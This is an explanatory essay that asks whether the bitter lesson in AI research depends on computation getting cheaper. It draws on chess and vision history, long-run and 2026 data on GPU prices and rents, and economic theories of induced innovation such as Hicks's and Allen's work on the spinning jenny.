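# Cheap Computation and the Bitter Lesson: Do General AI Methods Win Because Computing Gets Cheaper?

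## What does the bitter lesson say about the price of computation?

The bitter lesson is the claim that, over seventy years of artificial intelligence (AI) research, methods that draw on large amounts of computation have eventually beaten methods that draw on what people know about the problem. The name comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton. Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial, error and reward. The lesson is bitter for researchers who spent years teaching a machine what they knew and then saw a cruder method do better.

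In the second sentence of "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton says the "ultimate reason" general methods win is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or more broadly the "continued exponentially falling cost per unit of computation". He doesn't say how much of the lesson would hold if that cost stopped falling.

### Compute, general methods and engineered knowledge

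Compute means the arithmetic operations that go into training, testing or running an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Training adjusts a system's internal numbers until it does well on examples. Running the trained system then uses a little more compute for each answer or chess move. Developers can trade some training compute for running compute, and vice versa. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites experiments by Jones (2021) on versions of AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself board games. In them, a version with less training played equally well if it had more compute to look ahead during games.

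A general method uses little knowledge of any particular domain and improves as it gets more compute. Sutton names two families of general methods, search (trying out many possibilities) and learning. The alternative is engineered knowledge, where people write what they know about a domain into the system by hand as rules, features or special-purpose structure. An example is a chess program's rule for how much a rook is worth on an open file.

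"General" here describes where a method's skill comes from, so a general method can still serve a single narrow task. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of protein folding. As compute grows, the builders of a folding system need to know less about proteins, but the system still benefits from working only on proteins.

### How the argument runs

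Sutton's argument depends on the difference between two periods of time. Over the few years of a research project, a researcher has more or less the computers she started with. The obvious way to get a better result before the project ends is to build in knowledge, and Sutton grants that this "always helps in the short term". Over a slightly longer period, though, far more compute becomes available. Her program is poorly suited to use it, because the knowledge-based approach tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale, and because she spent time on rules instead of search or learning. Her results level off, while someone else's simpler program keeps improving with each new generation of machines and eventually passes hers.

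Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected the ratings and hardware of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The computing power behind the programs grew by 38% a year, and each tenfold increase came with a gain of 242 Elo points. For comparison, the best human player in history peaked at 2882 on the Elo scale. At those rates, if chess knowledge adds 100 points to a program, growth in computing power would produce the same gain in about three years.

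In the same figures, each gain of 242 points in playing strength takes ten times as much compute as the last. At a constant price, each gain therefore costs ten times as much as the one before, and the cost stays level only if the price of compute falls tenfold between gains. For this reason, Thompson and colleagues expect progress to slow in many fields if hardware stops improving.

### The four cases

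Sutton bases the pattern on four historical examples. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using massive, deep search on special hardware. Most computer-chess researchers had been working on programs that captured human understanding of the game, and they dismissed the victory as brute force.

Go followed about twenty years later. Programmers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, and that effort proved irrelevant or worse once DeepMind's programs combined search with learning. The first program started by learning from records of human games, and later versions learned from self-play alone.

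In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more computation. The statistical programs used hidden Markov models, which work out the most likely sequence of words behind a sequence of sounds. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on huge data sets, later used even more computation and even less built-in knowledge.

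Early computer vision methods looked for edges, simple solid shapes, or hand-designed features. Neural networks that assume little more than convolution (applying the same small filter across the whole image) replaced these methods. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points to a later example, transformers, a network design with fewer built-in assumptions. Transformers overtook convolutional networks in vision, but only with training sets far larger than the standard one million images.

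"The Bitter Lesson" supports its claim with four successes that its author picked himself, so they don't test it. Thompson and colleagues come closer to testing it, at least for chess and Go. They found that differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in strength among chess programs and 49% among Go programs. The chess figure probably overstates the effect of hardware, because hardware and ideas improved over the same decades and a regression of this kind cannot easily separate them. The same paper cites a finding that a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on a single 1994 personal computer.

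Deep Blue also relied on more chess knowledge than you would think from the essay. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and self-described outsider who wrote rough notes on the essay, consulted the Deep Blue team's account of the machine. Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second and judged them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from experts' analysis of games its predecessors had lost. One feature concerned the value of a rook whose file is blocked by a pawn that may be about to capture, and the builders thought it critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid, which seems right. Programs that used search beat those that didn't, but as of 1997 no program had beaten Kasparov using search without chess knowledge.

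### Two readings

Sutton writes that researchers have worked "as if the computation available to the agent were constant", and that if it were, human knowledge would be "one of the only ways to improve performance". By this account, the researchers who relied on human knowledge had a sound strategy for a world in which compute stays fixed, but they underestimated how much compute was coming.

The bitter lesson can be read in two ways. The universal reading treats it as a law about intelligence and methods, under which hand-built knowledge is the wrong basis for a mind no matter how much chips cost. The contingent reading treats it as a pattern that holds while computation gets cheaper and may fade or reverse when it doesn't.

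The essay supports both. Its closing paragraphs don't mention prices. Sutton argues there that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", that space, objects and symmetries belong to an endlessly complex outside world, and that people should build in only the methods that can discover such things. If that is true, it is true even when chips are expensive. His later remarks also support both. Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022) reports a 2022 talk in which he put the chance of human-like AI by 2030 at about one in four and expected the odds to rise each year after that because computing would keep getting cheaper. By July 2026 his emphasis had shifted. In Hu Hanyan's report of a conference speech, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (2026), he restates the lesson as a search for the basic principles of intelligence and does not appeal to cost.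 The same day he told Jin Yezi, in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (2026), that intelligence and computation are different things and that today's large language models waste a great deal of computation.

The bluntest statement of the contingent reading comes from the statistician David Donoho, who wrote in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that scaling "*sort of* made sense" for the half century in which Moore's law held. He also believed that hardware gains were nearly over, but that is a separate claim that should be settled with price data.

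Both readings differ from the slogan "scale is all you need", which *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) traces to the essay's reception and rejects. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates that "hard" version from a "soft" one, which holds that computation has historically beaten human knowledge. One can accept the soft version without knowing whether falling prices made it true.

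### Moravec's earlier version

The economic form of the argument is much older than Sutton's essay. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Hans Moravec (1976) estimated that the standard computer in AI laboratories was 1.6 million times too slow to match human vision. He claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known but no machine could run them, so researchers were "forced to expend our human resources trying to find computationally less intensive answers". He saw the same trade-off between human work and computation in ordinary programming, where a program in interpreted Lisp took less work to write than one in machine code but needed 10 to 100 times the computing power to run. The extra work of writing machine code is engineered efficiency, which reduces the computing power a system needs without building in knowledge of its domain.

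The shortage of computing power limited Moravec's own research. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) describes a program that steered a vehicle by television camera and needed several minutes of computing for each picture. Taking pictures at shorter intervals would have required very little extra programming and would almost certainly have helped, but he could not try it because test runs would have taken days or weeks.

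Moravec saw that cheaper computation would drive progress in AI long before most of his colleagues did, but he expected the results decades too early. The price of an electronic function had been falling tenfold every five years, and processor prices seemed to be collapsing. He thought a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a human brain within a decade. *GATE* (2025), a paper on an economic model of AI automation, calculates that Moore's law alone would have taken about forty years, until 2016, to close the gap in vision.

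John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, rejected the claim about known brute-force solutions. His *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) calls it "simply false" and proposes a check. By Moravec's own numbers, a newer laboratory computer should fully process one picture in 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. If a brute-force solution to vision existed, somebody could run it overnight and show the result, but nobody had. McCarthy did allow that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase in power. His objection still counts against any version of the lesson in which cheap compute is enough by itself. Sutton leaves room for it, since in his account of speech recognition, progress required both cheap computing power and somebody finding a way to use it well.

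Two decades later, Moravec (1998) reported evidence that bears directly on the two readings. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he wrote that the best robot programs were finely hand-crafted on machines running at one million instructions per second (1 MIPS), but at 100 MIPS programs had so many settings that learning adjusted them better than programmers could. Similarly, good programs for reading printed text used hand-built feature detectors at around 10 MIPS and trainable ones past 100 MIPS. So the ranking of the two approaches changed with the amount of compute available. Nielsen makes a similar guess about chess, though he admits he cannot back it up. He thinks AlphaZero's approach, on the hardware of 1997, would have lost badly to Deep Blue.

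Moravec also found that the power available to AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS between 1960 and 1990, although computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. Funding had shrunk, more research groups were sharing it, and they bought cheaper machines. So for those thirty years, the researchers Sutton faults for treating compute as constant were roughly right about their own laboratories. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that hand-written symbolic reasoning became central because scarce computation made drastic simplification unavoidable. Chess was a notable exception because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity, and chess is where search won first. This is one participant's history, with rough numbers, but it fits the contingent reading well. It also shows that falling prices don't give a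 field more computing power if it cuts its spending just as fast.

The two readings may be less opposed than they sound. General methods could be better given unlimited compute, as a universal law would imply, while the better approach this year still depends on the price of compute.

### What the essay leaves unclear

Nielsen's main complaint concerns this difference between the long run and this year. "Ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, so the essay offers little help to a researcher choosing a method for the next decade. He also doubts that the lesson applies as widely as the essay suggests, since operating systems and pocket calculators are conventional programs, and human mathematical insight has contributed far more to factoring large integers than faster chips have. Nielsen suspects that dismissing these examples as not AI problems defines AI as whatever hand-written methods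 are bad at. He quotes the DeepMind researcher Danilo Rezende, who thinks the lesson applies mostly where knowledge of a domain is weak or hard to express mathematically. Nielsen treats the lesson as a heuristic that should gradually weaken as Moore's law slows, though he guessed that the cost of computing might still fall by a factor of a million or more.

On the contingent reading, at least four things could break the pattern, the most obvious being expensive hardware. The economist Joy Buchanan (2026) points out in *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* that no known law of nature guarantees that AI will keep improving or that chips will keep getting cheaper. If chips stop getting cheaper, bigger budgets can hide this for a while. According to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of work by Sevilla and colleagues, the compute used in notable training runs doubled every 20 months before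 about 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and every five to six months afterwards. Cheaper chips alone could not have sustained the later pace.

Cheaper chips do not solve a shortage of data, because learning needs examples as well as compute. Knowledge engineered into a system can sometimes make up for the missing examples. The physicist Kyle Cranmer, whom Nielsen also quotes, says that some problems in particle physics are close to hopeless for standard deep learning until someone builds in the symmetries of the theory, and that learning without them seems to take far more data and compute.

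The third case is small devices, such as phones and robots. Their processors are fixed and their batteries are limited, so their programmers have a constant amount of compute to work with, whatever happens to prices in data centres. Moravec foresaw a partial solution in which large computers at the factory would do the training and each robot would carry only a copy of the result.

The last is cheap engineering labour. Sutton's essay mentions the price of compute but not wages, yet its argument depends on both, since the years of skilled work that go into hand-built knowledge make it poor value. If AI systems can do that work very cheaply, writing rules and features may become better value even while compute keeps getting cheaper.

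## Is computation still getting cheaper?

Computation got cheaper for people who buy chips at least until the end of 2025, but more expensive in 2026 for people who rent them. In 2023, Donoho thought hardware gains were nearly over, and the figures for the next year or so fitted that view well. Then a new generation of chips came out, and a dollar bought about twice as much computation as before.

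### The long record

The economist William Nordhaus assembled the best-known long series of computing costs in 2001. To compare machines built decades apart, he converted their speeds into "standard operations", a weighted mix of additions and multiplications. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a review by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, reports his finding that from 1940 on, the computing power a dollar buys grew by an average of 55% a year after inflation, or about tenfold every five years. He found no improvement before 1940.

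Growth was very uneven. Nordhaus found growth of less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, and around 80% a year from 1980 until he wrote. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, using a different data set, also found a slow period followed by faster growth. Over the long run, they found that price-performance rose tenfold every 5.6 years when measured in instructions per second, but every 7.7 years when measured in floating-point operations.

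Other long series give results closer to Nordhaus's, but some reuse the same numbers. Much of his data came from Moravec, as did much of the data behind a later estimate by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, so their agreement with Nordhaus is weaker evidence than it looks.

Prices then fell more slowly. AI Impacts found that from about 2011 to 2017, the price of the cheapest hardware fell at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years. At that pace, a dollar in 2017 bought only about two to four times as much arithmetic as in 2011. Yet in those years deep learning became the dominant approach in computer vision, and DeepMind's programs beat the best human Go players.

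### Measurements for AI chips

Most AI developers train their systems on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple operations at once. The research institute Epoch AI studied 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. For GPUs that appear in well-known machine learning papers, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but that figure rests on only 26 models, and its interval (1.54 to 3.13 years) includes the slower rate. Epoch AI suspects that the doubling time was shorter for these GPUs because AI laboratories started buying better ones over time, and it treats about 2.5 years as the more reliable estimate of how fast the hardware improved.

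A newer Epoch AI study divides the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers spent on them. By this measure, a dollar bought about 49% more performance each year after adjusting for inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Without the adjustment, the rate is 45%.

Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year, because buyers were mostly paying for the same chip, Nvidia's H100. It then roughly doubled each year as they switched to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which went from none of the spending in the third quarter of 2024 to about four-fifths by the end of 2025. A three-year trend that includes one such jump depends heavily on where it starts and stops. But Epoch AI also calculates that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in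 2016, which also comes to roughly 49% a year over nine years.

| Series | Period | What it counts | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, in AI Impacts | 1940–2001 | Standard operations | 55% | 1.6 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, in AI Impacts | Long run, to the 2000s | Floating-point operations | 35% | 2.3 years |
| AI Impacts | 2011–2017 | Cheapest hardware, 32-bit | 15–26% | 3.0–4.8 years |
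| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 2006–2021 | 32-bit operations | 33% | 2.46 years |
| Epoch AI, machine learning GPUs | 2006–2021 | 32-bit operations | 40% | 2.07 years |
| Epoch AI, chips sold | 2023–2025 | Operations times bits, weighted by spending | 49% | 1.7 years |

The last rows don't necessarily show an acceleration, because the studies measure different things. The older Epoch AI study gives a cheap gaming card the same weight as a data-centre chip, while the newer one weights each chip by the money spent on it.

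### What each measure counts

The measures differ most in how they treat number precision. A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and halving the bits per number usually lets it do about twice as many operations a second. Neural networks can work with less precise numbers, so developers have moved from 32-bit formats to 16-bit and shorter ones. If a measure counts every operation equally, this move looks like a price cut even when the chip is no better. The older Epoch AI study counts only 32-bit operations. The newer one weights each operation by its length in bits, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one.

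The type of operation measured can greatly change the estimated doubling time. Epoch AI's older study reviews an earlier estimate by Asya Bergal, who found a doubling time of 4.4 years for 32-bit operations and 1.8 years for a combined 16-bit multiply-and-add. Epoch AI doubts the 1.8-year figure because it comes from only nine data points.

Both Epoch AI studies also use the peak speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Real programs run slower because chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and because software is imperfect. The gap doesn't affect the growth rate if programs always reach the same fraction of the peak, but if memory and networks improve more slowly than arithmetic, the published rates are too high.

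Epoch AI's newer study uses only the purchase price of the chip or the module it comes on. A renter also pays for the rest of the server, the building, the electricity and the owner's profit. At $3.10 an hour, roughly the going rate for an H100 in November 2026, renting one for a full year costs about $27,000, slightly more than Epoch AI's figure of $26,000 for buying one in 2025.

The seller's margin affects purchase prices too. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, while Nvidia's GB300 gives only 2.3 times as much. Some of that gap comes from profit rather than engineering, because Google designs the TPU itself and pays its manufacturing partners little more than cost, while Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's margin. If competition cut that margin, compute would get cheaper for most buyers without any technical progress. A seller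 with enough market power could also keep the gains from a better chip instead of passing them on to buyers.

### Compute and wages

Sutton's argument depends on wages as well as the price of compute. Dror Poleg's *The Price of Compute Collapsed. The Price of Labor Didn’t* charts both, with each set to 100 in 2010. The compute line follows the best price available for 32-bit operations, and the labour line is the US Employment Cost Index, which tracks pay and benefits for civilian workers. The price of compute collapsed while the cost of labour kept rising.

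In Epoch AI's older figures, the amount of compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.46 years, which means the price of compute fell by a factor of about 22 between 2010 and 2021. Even if pay had stood still, an hour's pay would have bought about 22 times as much compute in 2021 as in 2010. Ordinary pay rises add little to that, so nearly all of the change in the price of labor relative to compute came from chips.

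Poleg warns that the gap does not measure whether machines can replace workers, because an operation and an hour of work are not equivalent units. The number of operations needed to save an engineer an hour depends on the method. For some tasks, no number of operations would have been enough in 2010, because nobody had a program that could use them. McCarthy made the same point about vision in 1976. The chart shows the direction of the relative price, but not the price at which replacing engineers with compute starts to save money.

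The chart also has two limits. Its labour line covers all civilian workers, whereas Sutton's argument concerns engineers, whose pay may have moved quite differently. Poleg carries the best chip to date forward each year, so his compute line can only fall or stay level, even if rents rise.

### Rents rose in 2026

GPU rents rose, though they did not triple, and almost nobody had expected any increase. Before the reversal, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis had called GPU rental a buyers' market. It quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that once Blackwell chips shipped in volume "you couldn't even give Hoppers away". Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H100 and H200.

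When SemiAnalysis published *The Great GPU Shortage*, customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026. The rent for an H100 then rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to 7 September, according to figures from the compute trading platform Ornn, reported in Jeong Seung-pil's (2026) *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Jeong attributes the rise to companies turning to older chips because they could not get enough of the newest ones. By then Huang was describing Nvidia's hardware as a durable, productive asset in high demand among renters.

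Rents for newer chips rose more. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* (2026) reports figures from Silicon Data, which publishes GPU price indices. The spot rent for a B200, a Blackwell chip, was 28% higher in November than in May. Over the same six months, the price of a 12-month contract rose 22% and that of a 24-month contract rose 14%. Wages do not rise that fast in an ordinary year, so for people renting Blackwell chips, compute became more expensive relative to labour, the opposite of what Sutton's argument assumes.

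Memory has also become more expensive. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices from 1 October, as TMTPost reported in *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* (2026). Its GPU prices rose by 17% to 21%, while the price of memory for its ordinary servers rose by about 41%. AI chips contain a lot of memory, so if memory stays expensive, they will cost more to build as well as to rent.

AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices fell during the year while GPU rents rose. He attributes the fall to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. In late November, Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* dropped from $0.79 to $0.65 per million tokens within a week. But this index can't be used to measure hardware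 costs, because it weights prices by use and so also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no company cuts its prices.

### Why the rental indices disagree

There is no single figure for the rise in rents. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The index covered only neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs), gave large rentals more weight and reduced the influence of extreme prices. The median gave equal weight to 36 listings from 34 providers. Large customers presumably bargain, and few of them pay the advertised rate.

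EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives another set of prices for late November but does not name the index they come from.

| Source | Date (2026) | Kind of price | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ornn, in Jeong | 7 September | Cloud rental | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 | – |
| Nebius, in TMTPost | From 1 October | One company's on-demand list price | $4.50 | $5.40 | $8.50 | $9.50 |
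| EconoTimes | 16 October | Completed neocloud rentals | $2.74 | – | – | – |
| EconoTimes | 12–18 October | Median advertised rate | $3.53 | – | – | – |
| Silicon Data | About 21 November | Rental index | $3.10 | – | $6.94 | $7.59 |
| EconoTimes | 28 November | Implied rental price | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 | $10.85 |

Of the two late-November rows, the last gives a price 37% above Silicon Data's for the B200 but 5% below it for the H100. The rows are a week apart, and the B200's price rose by 4.7% in that week, which explains only a small part of the B200 gap. Any percentage increase "since January" therefore depends on the chip, the kind of contract and the index, and taking the starting price from one index and the final price from another can greatly distort the result.

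*標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (Wu Chengyue, 2026) reports that S&P Global, which publishes reference prices for oil and gas, started publishing 16 daily prices for four Nvidia GPUs in December. For each chip, S&P prices capacity that customers can keep as long as they like separately from cheaper capacity that the provider may interrupt, and it gives both prices per hour and per million tokens.

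### Scarcity or a halt in progress?

The details of 2026 suggest that higher chip rents are due to scarcity. A halt in chip improvement could in principle also keep rents up, because old chips lose value mainly when better ones replace them.

An H100 does as many operations per second as it did when Nvidia launched it in 2022, so a 22% rise in its rent within a month has to come from the market. Silicon Data's B200 rents also rose clearly faster than those for the H100 and the older A100, and renters would have little reason to pay a growing premium for the newest chips if progress had halted. Rents on two-year contracts rose half as much as spot rents, which suggests that both buyers and sellers expected the shortage to ease.

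Older chips may also have held their value because of models that anyone can download and run. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that these models give old GPUs a longer useful life than accountants assume. Ornn runs a market in compute and has an interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, old chips can keep their value while new ones continue to improve.

By late November the shortage was easing in places. Two articles in The Information covered the change. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, and *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported brokers' accounts of start-ups that had committed to too much capacity. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh wrote that SpaceX had cut its rents for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, that Anthropic was returning chips, and that US curbs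 on Chinese customers might free up more. The rental indices showed no clear decline. In the week to 28 November the B300 fell by 5.7%, but the H200 rose by 14.7%. Swings of this size within weeks are normal when supply is short, and we can infer very little about chip design from them.

None of this proves that hardware kept improving in 2026. Epoch AI's series on chip sales stops at the end of 2025, so we don't yet know whether buyers got more computing power per dollar in 2026, and high memory prices may have reduced any gain. The cause hardly matters to a developer choosing a method this year, since she pays the same rent either way, but it matters a good deal for Sutton's claim, which is about a trend over decades.

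### Cheaper chips or bigger budgets?

His claim also depends on how much of the growth in compute came from falling prices. The compute in a training run is roughly the money spent on it multiplied by the operations each dollar buys. When two quantities multiply, their logarithms add:

growth in compute (log) = growth in price-performance (log) + growth in spending (log)

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the compute used in notable training runs has doubled every five to six months since about 2010, which means it grows about 4.5-fold a year, or 2.17 doublings. If price-performance grows 1.45-fold a year, or 0.54 doublings, cheaper hardware accounts for about a quarter of those doublings. The remaining 1.63 doublings, about a threefold increase each year, came from higher spending and any gains developers made by running their chips closer to peak speed.

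The answer is fairly robust to the choice of estimate. Epoch AI's inflation-adjusted 49% gives a share of 27%, and the ends of its interval give 20% and 34%. The share varied far more within the three years, from about 4% in the flat period before mid-2024 to nearly half while Blackwell was replacing earlier chips.

The 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute is the less certain input. It relies on public estimates, which Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says have typically been too high for his company's recent models. If compute grew only threefold a year, cheaper hardware's share would be 36%. The units also don't quite match, because training compute is a count of operations, while Epoch AI's newer series also weights each operation by the bit length of its numbers. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers gets about twice as many operations for the same money, and the gain wrongly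 shows up in this calculation as a bigger budget.

The sales figures in Epoch AI's newer study provide a check that doesn't depend on estimates of training runs. The chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 had about 40 times the combined performance of those sold in the first quarter of 2023. Buyers spent 16 times as much ($60 billion against less than $4 billion, in 2025 dollars), and each dollar bought 2.5 times as much performance. Measured in doublings, cheaper hardware again accounts for a quarter of the increase. The figures cover chips for serving users as well as for training, so the pattern isn't limited to a few giant training runs.

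Before 2010, by contrast, falling prices could explain most or all of the growth in training compute, which doubled every 20 months, or grew 52% a year. Nordhaus's 55% would explain all of that growth and Sandberg and Bostrom's 35% about 70% of it, though the periods don't match exactly. Falling prices alone could also have paid for most or all of the 38% yearly growth in the computing power behind chess programs.

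Sutton's "ultimate reason" fits the era of Deep Blue and the early speech recognisers well, but it fits the past fifteen years much less well, because most of the growth in computing since then came from companies willing to spend more. This weakens the case for citing today's large models as proof of what cheap chips can do.

Sutton can fairly reply that the billions companies now spend on computing are useful only because prices fell first. At Nordhaus's rate, a dollar bought several hundred billion times as much computing in 2001 as in 1940, and no budget could have made up for that difference. Splitting the growth in compute between lower prices and bigger budgets also doesn't explain why budgets grew. Perhaps they grew because compute had become cheap enough for AI to be worth paying for. Economists call one version of this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed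 in the nineteenth century that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it. The effect is not automatic, however. Phillips reports that as tokens got cheaper in 2026, customers used far more of them, but the growth of their spending slowed sharply.

Spending on AI chips also can't keep growing at its recent rate for nearly as long as the price of computation has been falling. It grew about 2.7 times a year between early 2023 and late 2025, and at that rate it would pass $1 trillion a quarter before the end of 2028. Before then, either compute has to grow more slowly or cheaper hardware has to supply a larger share of the growth.

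## How would relative prices decide between general and hand-engineered methods?

If compute gets cheaper while engineers cost the same, a firm has an obvious reason to use more compute and less engineering. Cheaper compute explains less clearly why anyone would invent new methods that use a lot of it, or why those methods would stay ahead once compute prices stop falling. Economists have argued about the same problem since the 1930s, with machines in place of compute and factory workers in place of engineers.

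### Hicks's theory

John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that an economy can take advantage of a cheaper input in three ways. Consumers buy more of the products that need a lot of it, firms adopt methods they already knew but that did not pay before, and inventors look for new methods. Hicks thought a change in relative prices was "itself a spur to invention", especially invention that saves the input that has become expensive. Economists call this induced innovation. Hicks used it to explain why most inventions seemed to save labour, since capital in Europe had been growing faster than the workforce for centuries. Other inventions, which he called autonomous, come from scientific discovery and have no particular tendency to save labour.

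Hicks also asked whether an induced invention would have been profitable at the old prices if somebody had known about it. Often it would not have been, and the invention helps firms adapt to the new prices. But sometimes it would have been profitable all along, and the price change only gave somebody a reason to look for it.

The two readings of the bitter lesson differ on whether learning methods would have been worth their cost at the old price of compute. If not, they depend on cheap compute, and hand-built knowledge could return if compute became expensive enough. If so, falling prices explain only when researchers found them. Moravec's evidence suggests that, at least in robotics, learning would not have been worth its cost on slower computers.

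How strongly firms respond to prices depends on the elasticity of substitution, which Hicks introduced in the same book. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. For compute (C, at price r) and engineering labour (L, at wage w):

elasticity of substitution = % change in C/L ÷ % change in w/r

The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Suppose the price of compute halves and wages stay the same. With an elasticity of 2, firms use four times as much compute per engineer, and their spending on compute doubles relative to spending on engineers. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use only about 1.4 times as much compute per engineer, and their relative spending on it falls by about 30%.

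The elasticity can change over time. Hicks reasoned that property owners must have received a much smaller share of British income in the Middle Ages than the roughly one-third they had by 1913, so capital and labour must have been substitutes for at least part of that time. But between 1880 and 1913, property owners' share of home-produced income fell from about 34% to 31% while capital grew, which implies an elasticity slightly below 1. He also expected the elasticity to fall in any economy that stopped inventing, because firms would use up the best applications of the cheap input first.

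### Expensive workers and new machines

The best-known historical case is nineteenth-century America. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, quotes the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk, who argued in 1962 that American manufacturers had a stronger reason than British ones to replace workers with machines. Land was plentiful and farming paid well, so factories had to offer high wages to attract workers.

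The argument is hard to test. *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion of Technical Change* (Thirtle and Ruttan, 1986) reviews several rival explanations. American factories may have relied on cheap natural resources more than on saving labour, or they may have replaced their machines sooner, so that the average machine was newer. One critic also objected that Habakkuk did not distinguish more machinery per worker from better machinery. In 1984 the evidence still looked contradictory enough to prompt a paper called *The Resolution of the Labor Scarcity Paradox*.

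Robert Allen, an economic historian at Oxford, made a more precise argument about the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that let one woman spin many threads at once. James Hargreaves developed it in Lancashire in the 1760s. A spinning wheel rarely cost more than a shilling, while a jenny with 24 spindles cost about 70 shillings.

Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, calculates the return on buying a spinning jenny. In his central case, a woman spins for 40% of a full working year and produces three times as much per hour with the jenny. That saves about 67 days of work a year, worth around 35 shillings at English wages. After 7 shillings for repairs, she gains 28 shillings a year from a 70-shilling machine that lasts ten years, a return of 38%. In France, the same 67 days were worth 30 livres, repairs took 14, and the jenny cost 140, so the return was only 2.5%.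 Other investments paid about 15%. For India, he gets a return of −5.2%, though he had to estimate the price of an Indian jenny.

Spinners' behavior fit these figures. Britain had about 20,000 jennies by 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, even though a French official had obtained one in 1771 and the government promoted the machine.

Allen treats the jenny's invention separately from its adoption. Hargreaves needed no new science, but he needed several years of trial and error, which Allen thinks cost at most £500. Nobody had a reason to spend that money in a country where spinners would not buy the machine. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, Allen applies the same reasoning to the steam engine and the coke blast furnace, where the incentive came from cheap coal as well as high wages. The step from adoption to invention matters most for the bitter lesson,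 but it is weaker than the calculation about adoption, because the returns show that Hargreaves had a market without showing that wages led him to the idea.

Other historians dispute the wages themselves. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider, in *Spinning the industrial revolution*, found that hand spinning was badly paid and that wages did not rise much before the jenny arrived. Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, replied that their records show what women earned but not how many hours they worked, and that many of the women were in charity schemes or still learning to spin. He agrees that most spinners earned little but thinks this is because they worked part-time. His calculation depends on the wage for a full day's work, which the sources rarely give directly. The high-wage account of the jenny is therefore plausible but not settled.

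### Salter's objection

The economist W. E. G. Salter thought induced innovation rested on a mistake. A competitive firm adjusts its inputs until the last dollar it spends on each one brings in the same amount. No input is then more expensive than another in a sense that matters to the firm. Thirtle and Ruttan quote him as saying that when labour costs rise, "any advance that reduces total cost is welcome", whether it saves labour or capital.

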